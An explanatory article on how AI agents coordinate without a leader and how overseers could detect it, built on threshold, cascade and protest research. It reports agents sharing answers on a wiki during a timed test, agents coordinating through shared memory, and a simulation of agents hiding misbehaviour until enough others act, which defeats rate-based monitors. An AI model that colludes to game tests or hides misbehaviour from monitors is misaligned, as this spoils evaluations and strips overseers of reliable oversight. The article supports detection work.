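# Leaderless coordination among AI agents and how overseers could detect it

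## What leaderless coordination is

Leaderless coordination occurs when many people, animals or machines act in ways that serve one outcome, although nobody organised them and they may never have agreed on anything. Sociologists have studied it for decades in riots, strikes and protest movements. In 2026 it also became a practical problem for companies that run large numbers of AI systems.

In June of that year OpenAI was running a timed test in which AI systems had to look up figures on public statistics websites. The questions came in rounds, usually five. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, where four researchers made the episode public, gives an example in which a system had almost sixteen minutes for the first question and, after a long pause, 65 seconds for a follow-up. Each system ran for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. Some found that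 they could edit a German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in ten years, and they began to leave their questions and answers on it. A system on its fourth question could then help another that was still on its second. The wiki had not been built for them, and, as De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) point out in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, nobody had asked them to cooperate.

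### Agents, overseers and joint action

An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out an assigned task over many steps. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so a crowd of agents may in one sense be a single model run many times. The *overseer* is the developer, operator or regulator responsible for noticing and stopping unwanted behaviour by agents.

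*Joint action* means many agents doing things that serve one outcome, whether or not they agreed to. Philosophers usually also require a certain kind of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case from John Searle, in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. On Searle's view, only the dancers act together, because each intends to run as part of something that "we" are doing. Some philosophers doubt that intention is essential, since people may jointly ruin an environment that none of them meant to harm.

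The wide sense is more useful to an overseer. It is hard to establish what a language model intends, if it intends anything, and answers leaked by a thousand agents spoil a test whatever the agents intended. The wide sense covers the agents on the wiki but not the picnickers, who act alike without anyone's running helping anyone else.

*Leaderless* means that no planner starts and directs the joint action. Somebody always goes first, and coordinators may appear once things are under way.

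### Four ways of coming to act alike

If an overseer finds a thousand agents doing the same odd thing, at least four explanations are possible, and they call for different responses.

The rain in Searle's park is a *common cause*, a shared input that makes everyone act alike without influencing one another. For AI agents, the shared input may be the task, the instructions or the model itself. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study built on coordination games, found that language models made far more similar choices than people did, even when matching brought them no reward. The telling evidence of a common cause is that agents still act alike in isolation, just as picnickers who could not see one another would still start running when the rain started.

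Coordination can also arise from *copying what is visible*. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1969 experiment in which Stanley Milgram's team had helpers stand and stare up at nothing, and crowds gathered to stare with them. Such copying can be reasonable. Suppose that people decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Each has a private hint that is right more often than wrong, and can see what earlier people did but not what hints they had. If the first two adopt, the third does best to adopt too, even against her own hint. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, so the people after her face the same decision and also adopt. Economists call this an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which people follow earlier actions and disregard their own information. Everyone can end up wrong because of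 the first two choices. But a little new information may be enough to reverse a cascade, so an observer can test for one by changing what is visible and checking whether behaviour changes with it.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses a boring lecture as one example of *responding to how many others act*: everybody wants to leave, but nobody does because not enough others have left yet. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. People learn nothing about the lecture's quality from the first departures, but each empty seat makes it easier to leave, much as a growing crowd lowers a rioter's chance of arrest. Granovetter therefore thought "contagion" was the wrong word. One way to recognise a threshold is to make acting easier without waiting for others to act first. If the chair announces that people may leave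 whenever they like, those who were only waiting for others to go will leave at once.

In practice, copying and thresholds are easy to confuse, because whatever many others do is usually also easy to see. The wiki happened to separate the two, because its list of recent edits showed only the latest ones, so a page with many contributors could be missing from it. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents responded mainly to what was visible.

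Searle's dancers stand for *explicit agreement or command*. An observer can look for an arrangement made before the action, such as a rehearsal, an order, or an accepted proposal. An observer can also watch how people respond when something goes wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, holds that people who share an intention intend their separate plans to fit together. If two people have agreed to paint a house and one brings green paint while the other brings purple, they will try to resolve the conflict. Picnickers who find the shelter full have no shared plan to fix.

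Real cases mix these routes. Instances of one model may invent similar tricks because they are the same model, then copy whichever trick they can see, and later start giving each other instructions. An overseer therefore has to work out how much each route contributes at each stage.

### Why watching alone does not settle it

The economist Charles Manski named the general difficulty the reflection problem. Members of a group tend to behave alike, either because each responds to the others or because all of them have similar traits and circumstances. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the observer to someone who knows no optics and watches a person and a mirror image move at nearly the same moment. Watching more won't show the observer whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Answering that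 requires an outside assumption or an experiment.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) makes the same point with a question parents ask children, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian may jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, or because the two became friends through a shared taste for danger. The two explanations look much the same afterwards. Restraining Joey beforehand would distinguish them, because it would keep Ian off the bridge only if Joey influenced him.

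AI agents are comparatively easy to test in isolation. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a design in which some agents pick items from a catalogue on their own, while others see how often earlier agents recommended each item. The isolated agents show what the model would have done without influence. Any further convergence among the others comes from influence, and running the same population several times shows whether it ends up in the same place. An overseer with access to the model could run a similar comparison after an incident. An outsider with only a log could not, and so couldn't tell whether the agents had influenced one another or would have made the same choices independently.

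A wrong answer can lead the overseer to the wrong remedy. If the agents' behavior has a common cause, separating them will achieve nothing, and the overseer has to change the task or the model. If the agents are copying each other, the overseer has to find out what they can see. Granovetter's warning also applies here, since a result produced by a thousand agents is poor evidence about the dispositions of any one of them.

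### Traces in a shared medium

Most of the agents on the wiki never interacted directly, and many had stopped running before the agents that read their notes started. A *shared medium* connected them. This is any place that many agents can read and write, such as a wiki, a cache or a file store.

Biologists call this kind of coordination *stigmergy*, a term the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to describe termites repairing a nest. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) explains that the termites at first drop mud more or less at random. Each deposit stimulates other termites to add mud in the same spot, so heaps grow into columns and columns meet in arches. The termites have no plan of the nest and send each other no messages, but respond to what has already been built. Heylighen defines stigmergy more generally as a process in which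 an action leaves a trace in some medium and the trace stimulates a further action. In a companion article, *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (2016), Heylighen counts strangers' edits to Wikipedia as another instance.

Engineers often build such media on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues among the ways language-model agents can work together without messaging one another. Overseers face a harder case when agents coordinate through something that nobody thinks of as a medium.

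Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested how little agents need to coordinate. They gave four agents a short sum each and a small shared store of named entries. The instructions described the store as a place for intermediate work and did not mention other agents. Two of the four agents held halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838 and another those of 861298, and both had to report the product of the two totals, though neither had the other's number. Each saved its own total (39 and 34), listed the store's entries again, found one it had not written, read it, and submitted the correct product, 1326.

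With a shared store, both members of the pair answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built from a written description. When each agent instead had a private store that looked exactly the same, both answered correctly in 0 of 50 runs in either version. Since the model and the task had not changed, a common cause cannot explain the successes. Agents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read something by another agent in 50 of 50 runs when the instructions included the bland sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without it.

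The experiment needs careful interpretation because the agents could solve their problem only with a stranger's number, and the task itself suggested the names under which to save the halves. Looking at another agent's entry is also not always coordination. In the same run, an agent with an unrelated sum opened an entry that a fourth agent had overwritten, judged the value wrong and submitted its own correct answer. Still, the paired agents contributed different numbers that fitted together, so a detector that looks only for agents doing the same thing could miss this kind of cooperation.

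Shared media also matter because they affect what people know about each other's knowledge. Suppose every student in a class has heard that the teacher will be late, but each thinks she may be the only one who has. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls the earlier state mutual knowledge and the later one *common knowledge*, and notes that people typically need some shared understanding of this kind to coordinate. It lets each person count on the others. A notice on a public page can create common knowledge just as the spoken remark does, but a thousand private letters with the same text would not. Agents can sometimes coordinate without it, as the agents with the divided sum did with no announcement and no information that a partner existed.

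### How to judge a warning

A *warning sign* is something observable before or early in joint action that makes the action more likely. Its usefulness depends on four quantities, which forecasters of unrest and builders of AI monitors both need.

The *base rate* is how often the event happens. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of events that the alarms caught. *Lead time* is the interval between an alarm and the event it warns of. Precision, recall and lead time trade off against each other. An official who predicts a riot every morning will miss none, but people will soon stop listening. One who waits until windows break will nearly always be right, but the warning will come too late to help. A low base rate makes high precision harder to achieve, because when riots are rare, even a careful alarm will go off on many quiet days for each day with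 a riot.

Short warning may be a particular worry with AI agents. The LessWrong post *Would we see it coming?* simulates agents that hide a tendency to misbehave until enough others have shown theirs. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate of misbehaviour detects nothing until the change has begun, and the more alike the agents are, the less time is left after that. Identical agents all switch at once, leaving no time at all. As the post acknowledges, these results come from simulations, not data from real agents.

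### Why look at protest

Riots and protest waves are the best-studied cases of large numbers of people acting together without a chain of command. The people who study them are mostly in a position like an overseer's. They are outsiders who cannot read minds, so they rely on what they can observe, such as who turned up, what people said in public, and how fast the numbers grew. Governments have tried to predict such events and often failed, which leaves a record of missed warnings and false ones. Protest research is therefore a reasonable place to look for ideas.

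People in a crowd vary in temper and circumstances, while agents may be copies of one model. A crowd also includes people who remember how things were last year, and De Marzo and colleagues stress that the wiki's population had no such members. Protesters risk arrest or injury, but it is unclear what comparable risk, if any, an agent faces. Agents can act within minutes and at any hour. Their overseers can log what they do, rerun them under changed conditions and switch them off, whereas no government can rerun a demonstration. People also had every right to hold many of the demonstrations that governments wanted to foresee.

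## Granovetter's riot of one hundred people and the threshold model

The best-known model of leaderless action begins with 100 people milling around in a square. Granovetter gives each person a different threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts the riot alone by breaking a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

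If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The other 99 people are the same, and the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

A person's threshold is the point at which, in their view, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, since one may be angrier and the other less afraid of arrest. A person's threshold also varies from one riot to the next, depending on how dangerous, exciting or important each one seems.

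### The rule behind the riot

Let *r* be the share of the crowd that is rioting, and let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. *F* is called the cumulative distribution of thresholds. If 60% of the crowd is rioting now, then at the next step the rioters will be exactly those people whose thresholds are 60% or lower. So the share at the next step is *F* of the share at this step:

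*r*(t + 1) = *F*(*r*(t))

Participation stops changing when the number of people acting, *r*, equals the number willing to act at that level, *F(r)*. In the first square, this happens only once all 100 people are rioting. When one person is rioting, two are willing, and when two are rioting, three are willing. In the altered square, one person is rioting and only one is willing, so the process stops. If a second person had joined for any reason, even by mistake, three people would have been willing, and the riot would have grown to 100.

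Real crowds are unlikely to have one person at every threshold, so Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions. He kept the average threshold at 25% and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ. The table applies the rule to two such large crowds, one with a standard deviation of 12 points and the other with 13, starting with nobody rioting.

| Step | Share rioting, standard deviation 12 | Share rioting, standard deviation 13 |
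|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 44.9% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 100% |

Rioting stops spreading at about 4% of the first crowd but reaches everyone in the second. Someone counting rioters would have had trouble telling the crowds apart early on, because growth slows in both for the first four steps. Growth then picks up in the second crowd, and more than half of all its rioters join in the last two steps. Granovetter found that the outcome changes abruptly when the standard deviation of the thresholds is about 12.2. As the standard deviation rises toward that value, the final number of rioters in a crowd of 100 gradually increases to about six, and just above it the number jumps to nearly 100. He could offer no sociological reason for the jump, which comes purely from how the thresholds combine.

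The crowd that stalled has three possible resting points, at 4%, just under 9% and 100% participation. The one at 4% is *stable*. If a few extra people join and are free to leave again, participation sinks back, because fewer people are willing to riot at the new level than are already rioting. The one just under 9% is *unstable*. Slightly below it, participation falls back to 4%, and slightly above it, participation climbs to 100%. As Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, the stable points on a graph are those where *F* crosses the diagonal line from above. The gap between 4% and 9% is this crowd's margin of safety, but an observer can't tell how wide it is from the crowd's behaviour at rest.

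Wiedermann and colleagues also object that, with the threshold distributions people usually assume, the model ends with either almost nobody or everybody acting, which rarely happens. They instead divide the population into people who will certainly act, people who never will, and people whose choice depends on others, and apply the threshold rule only to the last group. Participation can then settle between the number of people certain to act and the number who might ever act.

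### What an outcome reveals about the people

Granovetter imagined how newspapers would cover his two crowds. The first story would describe "a crowd of radicals", and the second a "demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens. Both reporters would be wrong, because the crowds are almost identical.

Inferring people's dispositions from a result can also mislead when everybody does the same thing. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or particularly want to. They joined in because none of them could admit this to the others without losing status. An observer who knew only that the group stole cars would have concluded that all the boys were keen to do it.

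Chance alone can make the same population look calm one day and violent the next. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, and a 14% chance of containing exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So just over half of crowds will have at most one rioter, though a crowd that matched the city exactly would riot in full. Chance also affects comparisons between cities. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident will probably stay quiet, while a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one large riot, even if its residents are no more inclined to riot. Granovetter suggested that this might help explain why, in Seymour Spilerman's studies of American racial disorders from 1961 to 1968, the size of a city's black population mattered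 far more than other features of the city.

An observer who knew the thresholds could do better, but they are hard to measure before anyone has acted. Afterwards, the order in which people joined gives a rough estimate, and researchers later used a similar method to estimate thresholds from online messages in Spain's 2011 protests. Granovetter reports an early attempt at prediction by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's background related to her threshold, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When background explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did far better than standard methods, and many of its predictions were nearly exact. When background explained less than half, the model did worse than the standard methods, so rough knowledge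 of thresholds may be worse than none. Some of the background facts could not have been known in advance, so even the good results should be discounted somewhat.

The model is also little use when people act alike because of a common cause, like the picnickers in the rain. If nearly everyone's threshold is either 0% or 100%, Granovetter considers the model effectively falsified for that case.

### Who can see whom

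In the square, everybody responds equally to everybody else. Granovetter relaxed this by letting friends count double. A man with a threshold of 50% would stay out if 48 of 100 people were rioting. But if he has 20 friends there and 15 of them are rioting, the double weighting gives him a count of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. In simulations of the original square, friendship usually stopped the riot from spreading. Most combinations of friendships and weights left one rioter as the most common result, because the chain of 100 depended on every person reacting to the exact total.

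*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) extends the threshold model to a sparse network in which people see only their neighbours. Each person acts once a given fraction of those neighbours has acted. With a threshold of 18%, one active neighbour is enough to move someone with five neighbours (20%) but not someone with six (17%). Watts calls people who will follow a single neighbour *vulnerable*. A small shock can grow into a cascade across the network only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that spans it. Once that cluster has acted, people who need more than one active neighbour have several, and they act too.

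Large cascades are therefore possible only when the average number of ties falls within a certain range. With too few ties the behaviour cannot spread, and with too many, one active neighbour makes too little difference to anyone. Near the upper end of the range, where people had about six neighbours on average, only one of 1,000 simulated shocks produced a giant cascade, and the rest died out almost at once. That shock looked no different beforehand from the others, so an observer would have learned very little from a long record of harmless incidents.

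Watching the best-connected people would not always help either. Watts found that they were much more likely than others to set off a cascade in sparser networks, but not in dense ones, where ordinary members triggered more cascades because there were more of them. He also found that cascades were possible under a wider range of conditions when people's thresholds varied more, but under a narrower range when their number of ties varied more.

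Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, separate *simple contagions*, such as colds and football scores, which can spread through a single contact, from *complex contagions*, which a person takes up only after contact with at least two different sources. If each meeting with someone who has a cold carries a chance *P* of infection, then *E* meetings carry a chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*, even if they are all with the same person. A risky protest is different, because five requests from one friend still count as only one source. Additional sources matter because an action may be worthwhile only if enough others contribute. A strange story is also more credible from several people, a new practice seems more legitimate when several friends have adopted it, and strong feelings build up in gatherings.

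This affects where an observer should look. Acquaintances in distant places spread news well, because a single link can carry it into a new community. The same link can fail to carry a complex contagion, because the person at the far end hears from only one source. A complex contagion needs *wide bridges*, meaning several overlapping ties between two groups. Centola and Macy suggest that this may partly explain why social movements so often spread between neighbouring places. But *Complex contagions* (2022), a review chapter, points out that large networks of peers on sites such as Facebook can also form wide bridges over great distances.

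The result depends on the assumption that people never act below their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that a little randomness in people's decisions reverses the result, so that distant ties speed up the spread of threshold behaviour too.

### Randomness can start a stalled group

In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, so someone with a threshold of 25 will never act if participation stays at 24. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, asked what happens if people are slightly erratic. They kept the thresholds but made the chance of acting rise smoothly with participation. The chance is one half when participation is exactly at a person's threshold. In their main setting, it is about 2% when participation is 20 points below the threshold and about 98% when it is 20 points above.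 Averaged over all levels of participation, people deviate from the exact threshold rule about 3% of the time. People can also stop acting, which the original model did not allow.

The simulations used 100 randomly drawn crowds of 100 people, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, right at Granovetter's switching point. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds and the riot failed in the rest, so an observer who knew the population's distribution of thresholds could predict little about any one crowd. When people behaved erratically, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 steps. Making individuals less predictable therefore made the group more predictable. An occasional person who joins too early fills the kind of gap that stopped the altered square at one rioter. The result also held when a sharp threshold with a flat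 3% error rate replaced the smooth curve, which shows that the randomness caused it, not the smoothness.

Random behaviour barely improved predictability in groups of ten, but in groups of 1,000, with thresholds scaled up in proportion, everyone was acting within ten steps. A large group has more chances for somebody to act before their threshold is reached, and its mix of thresholds varies less from one sample to the next.

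Randomness also set off some groups that had seemed safely quiet. In the extreme case, everyone in a group has a threshold of 1, so each person will act once one other person does. With exact thresholds, nobody goes first. Macy and Evtushenko found that chance could lead someone to act first, an effect they call *spontaneous instigation*. This started cascades even in some groups whose members had fairly high thresholds and which had reliably failed without randomness. The results for these groups became harder to predict, since some took off and others did not. People also dropped out by chance, but this never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

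These results come from simulations, and the suggestion that spontaneous instigation may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring remains a conjecture. The predictability applies only to a group's final state, and an observer who doesn't know the thresholds still cannot tell which kind of group they are watching.

### Identical copies: an illustration

A crowd of AI agents may consist of copies with the same threshold, in which case the cumulative distribution of thresholds is a single step. As an invented example, suppose that in each period every agent has a 0.002 probability of spontaneously doing something unwanted, independently of the others, and that all the rest join once five have done it. The rest will then join only if at least five agents happen to act spontaneously in the same period.

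Among 1,000 agents, the expected number of spontaneous acts is two, and the chance of five or more is about 5%. That chance rises to about 37% among 2,000 agents and about 97% among 5,000, where the expected number is ten. A cascade therefore goes from unlikely to nearly certain as the group grows, even though the individual agents behave no differently. A developer who tested agents one at a time would see a spontaneous act about once in 500 trials. One who ran a single trial with 1,000 agents would most likely see a few isolated acts or none, and might conclude that 5,000 agents would produce only a few more. Running the agents for longer also makes a cascade more likely. If the count restarts each period, 1,000 agents have about a two in three chance of at least one cascade over 20 periods.

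The result depends on the threshold being a *number* of others. If agents instead join once 0.5% of the group has acted, the threshold is still five agents in a group of 1,000 but rises to 25 in a group of 5,000, and the chance of a cascade in the larger group drops to roughly one in 20,000. Which version applies depends partly on what agents can see. A public page shows the entries agents have left but not how many agents read it and left nothing, so a fixed number may often be the more realistic assumption. Researchers have since directly measured how language models respond to the number of others who have acted, and these measurements could replace the invented step.

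Independence is also a strong assumption, since a common cause may make the oddities occur in the same period. Moderate clustering would usually make a cascade more likely among 1,000 agents and somewhat less certain among 5,000.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Everything so far assumes that people are more willing to join when more others do. Economists then call joining a *complement*. They call it a *substitute* if people are less willing to join when more others do, as when someone skips the washing-up because enough people are already in the kitchen. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested which applied to the annual 1 July march by Hong Kong's democrats.

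A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many fellow participants in the study they thought were planning to. Students earned a bonus for accurate guesses. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after it they asked all the students whether they had gone. A total of 1,234 students completed the three surveys. Learning the true figure raised expectations among students who had guessed too low and lowered them among those who had guessed too high, so the experiment could test the effects of both changes.

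In both groups, attendance moved the opposite way from expectations. Among students who had guessed too low, the news raised expected turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, but only 1.4% of those who received it attended, compared with 3.5% of those who did not receive it. Among students who had guessed too high, the news lowered expected turnout by about 9.5 points, but 7.3% of those who received it attended, compared with 0.9% of those who did not receive it.

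The percentages come from only 37 marchers among 1,234 students. Of those who had guessed too high, 18 out of 248 marched after hearing the news, and one out of 113 marched without it. The difference among those who had guessed too low is statistically weaker. Attendance was also self-reported, although a separate test suggested that these students answered honestly about most sensitive political views. But the obvious sources of bias would have worked against the finding. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took high turnout as a sign that the cause was good, should have been more likely to march after learning that more people were going.

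Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons, each with only suggestive evidence. Participants may want the march to reach a certain size and feel less needed once others seem likely to achieve that. The students also thought a crackdown was more likely if the march was large. Finally, going to a small march is a stronger sign of a person's commitment.

They don't generalize this to all protests. Joining is more likely to be a substitute in a long-running movement, where good turnout is an aim in itself, and under a government that tolerates small protests but might suppress large ones. It is more likely to be a complement in a single uprising that will either topple the regime or be crushed. If all protest is illegal, a crackdown is almost certain at any size, and a larger crowd only lowers each person's risk. Granovetter's window-breakers are closer to this second situation than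 to an annual summer march.

If willingness falls steadily as participation rises, the response curve slopes downward and can cross the diagonal only once. There is no tipping point for a small push to cross, though participation may swing up and down before it settles, or keep swinging. Willingness can also rise and then fall. Granovetter mentions cautious people who might join a riot when half the crowd has joined but leave when 90% have, for fear of reprisals.

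Attending one protest can still make people more likely to attend another. In a follow-up experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used indirect payments to get a random group of Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed.

Agents that share a page of answers could show both patterns at once. Each new answer makes the page more worth reading, so reading is a complement. Each answer also leaves less for the next agent to add, so writing may be a substitute.

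## Leipzig in 1989 and protest as a source of information

In the threshold model, people respond to the size of a crowd because it changes what they would gain or risk by joining. A crowd can also change what people believe. In communist East Germany, the German Democratic Republic (GDR), anyone who disliked the government had good reason to keep quiet, so most people could not tell how many others felt the same way. Weekly marches in Leipzig in the autumn of 1989 gave people a way to find out.

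### Thirteen Mondays

In June 1953, about 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt that the government crushed. After that, mass demonstrations were unheard of until 1989, as the political scientist Susanne Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997).

The Leipzig marches grew out of prayers for peace that a small congregation had held on Mondays at St Nicholas Church since the early 1980s. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country. Agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tore the banners down, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). On 18 September the police used violence and arrested people. A week later they blocked the roads to the market after the prayers, so the crowd went to a large square instead, joined people who had been waiting in side streets, and marched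 along the city's ring road for the first time. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts the turnout at about 5,000, while The Local, a news site, puts it at 8,000. The police, whom the local museum describes as obviously surprised, did not intervene.

Up to 20,000 people marched the following Monday, according to the same museum's page *October 2, 1989*. The next march, on 9 October, was probably the most frightening. The authorities expected violence and prepared for it, and party leader Erich Honecker's order about expected "riots" was still in force. Historians do not know whether there was also a special order to shoot, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*. About 70,000 people came anyway and stayed calm, and local leaders held back. West German television reported the march, which encouraged people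 elsewhere in East Germany to protest, according to The Irish Times' *Leipzig churches hit back at new far right threat* (2022).

Honecker had resigned by 23 October, when an estimated 250,000 people marched, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

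| Monday | Estimated turnout | Average weekly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 | |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 | 2.5 to 4 times |
| 9 October | 70,000 | about 3.5 times |
| 23 October | 250,000 | about 1.9 times |
| 6 November | over 300,000 | about 1.1 times |

These are rough crowd estimates from different sources, but the pattern is clear enough. The crowds kept getting larger while their growth slowed.

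The autumn series ran for thirteen consecutive Mondays, until 18 December. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994), the main study of the marches, covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles, the last of them in 1991. East Berlin had the largest demonstration of autumn 1989, on 4 November, but a larger share of the population turned out in Leipzig.

### What people at home could learn from a march

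Lohmann's explanation starts from citizens' different experiences of their government. One person might have had a good career under it, while another might have lost a job after applying to leave the country. Neither knew how typical their experience was, and asking strangers was risky. Marching was informative because it was risky too. Few people would risk arrest over a mild complaint, so those who marched probably had serious ones.

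People who stayed at home could learn about the government from the turnout. If more people marched than they had expected, they concluded that the government was worse than they had thought, and some joined the next march. If fewer did, they drew the opposite conclusion. A march of 20,000 that everybody expected would change few minds, whereas a march of 5,000 could change many if people had expected 500. A small protest can therefore weaken a government, and a movement can collapse soon after a huge march.

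How much onlookers learn from a protest also depends on who marches. A lifelong opponent of communism would protest against almost any communist government, so onlookers learn little about this one from seeing her in the street. They learn more from a shop assistant with moderate views who has never protested before, because she would take the risk only if her own experience of the government had been bad. In the model, onlookers discount extremists, and the movement needs moderates to succeed.

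Danger makes it harder to infer discontent from turnout. Suppose 5,000 people march. If one discontented person in ten is willing to take the risk, 50,000 people are discontented. If only one in a hundred is willing, 500,000 are. An onlooker has to judge how frightened people are to estimate how many are discontented.

Lohmann attributes the slow decline of the later demonstrations to people having less to learn from each new march once the earlier ones had made the discontent public. The decline fits this theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the old leadership was gone and the border was open by then.

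The march of 9 October is hard to interpret because people learned from it both that 70,000 of their neighbours would march and that the security forces would let them. Learning that marching had become safer might by itself explain much of the rise to 250,000 two weeks later, even if nobody changed their mind about the government. Lohmann acknowledges in a note that people in a more complex model could judge how repressive the government was from what the police did at demonstrations.

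A recent study in a much freer setting also suggests that turnout can convince people a movement is strong without changing their own opinions. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run around a German national election. Learning about the turnout at major climate demonstrations made people think the movement more effective, but it did not change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote. This does not refute Lohmann, because Germans can now discuss climate policy openly, so a march has less to reveal than it did in Leipzig in 1989.

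### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran puts more weight on concealment. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he distinguishes a person's *private preference*, what she really wants, from her *public preference*, what she expresses in front of others. *Preference falsification* means misrepresenting one's private preference in public because of social or political pressure. An East German who wanted the government gone but cheered at its parades was falsifying her preference.

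People who privately oppose the government are uncomfortable pretending to support it, but speaking out is dangerous. The danger shrinks as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold, the level of public opposition at which she stops pretending. These thresholds combine the same way as those of Granovetter's rioters.

Thresholds can also fall without any visible change. Suppose a woman would once have joined the opposition only if 60% of the population had done so, but after years of shortages she would join at 20%. If public opposition stands at 1%, she will behave as before. Thousands of people could change in this way without the police or their neighbours noticing.

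Both sides can therefore be surprised. Officials see an obedient population and think they are secure, while opponents see it and conclude that they are almost alone. Those opponents then stay quiet, and their silence misleads others who share their views. In Kuran's view, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, and so gave governments they despised an "aura of invincibility".

Kuran had published the theory in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) in April 1989, five months before the Leipzig marches. He argued that a government that looks unshakeable can lose its support after a slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition, and that trivial events can cause that rise. The theory explains why such a collapse is possible, but not when it will happen. Kuran predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people, however obvious their causes seem afterwards.

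Some officials had better information than the public. Lohmann describes polls by the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig, which usually questioned more than 1,000 people. Respondents answered in writing and in groups to keep them anonymous. Most citizens never knew the results. Kuran notes that in Czechoslovakia, every issue of the official bulletin on public opinion included a reminder to pollsters not to show it even to friends. A government could use such polls to learn about private preferences while keeping its citizens from learning about one another's. But even an honest poll about preferences would not have shown how many others had to protest before each person would join.

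### When following others hides what they know

Lohmann took the term "informational cascade" from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), but she describes almost the reverse process. In her account, marching in Leipzig revealed what people knew about the government. In the 1992 model, people in a cascade copy earlier choices, so others learn nothing new from their actions.

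Suppose that villagers decide one after another whether to plant a new kind of corn, which is in fact better than the old one. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier villagers chose but not what hints they had, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. The first two villagers can then do one of three things:

- *Both plant it.* The first has a favourable hint with probability 0.7. The second then plants too if his own hint is favourable (0.7), or if it is unfavourable and the coin favours planting (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The probability that both plant is 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%.
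- *Both refuse.* The same reasoning gives 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 19.5%.
- *They disagree.* This happens the remaining 21% of the time. Their choices cancel out, and the third villager is in the same position as the first.

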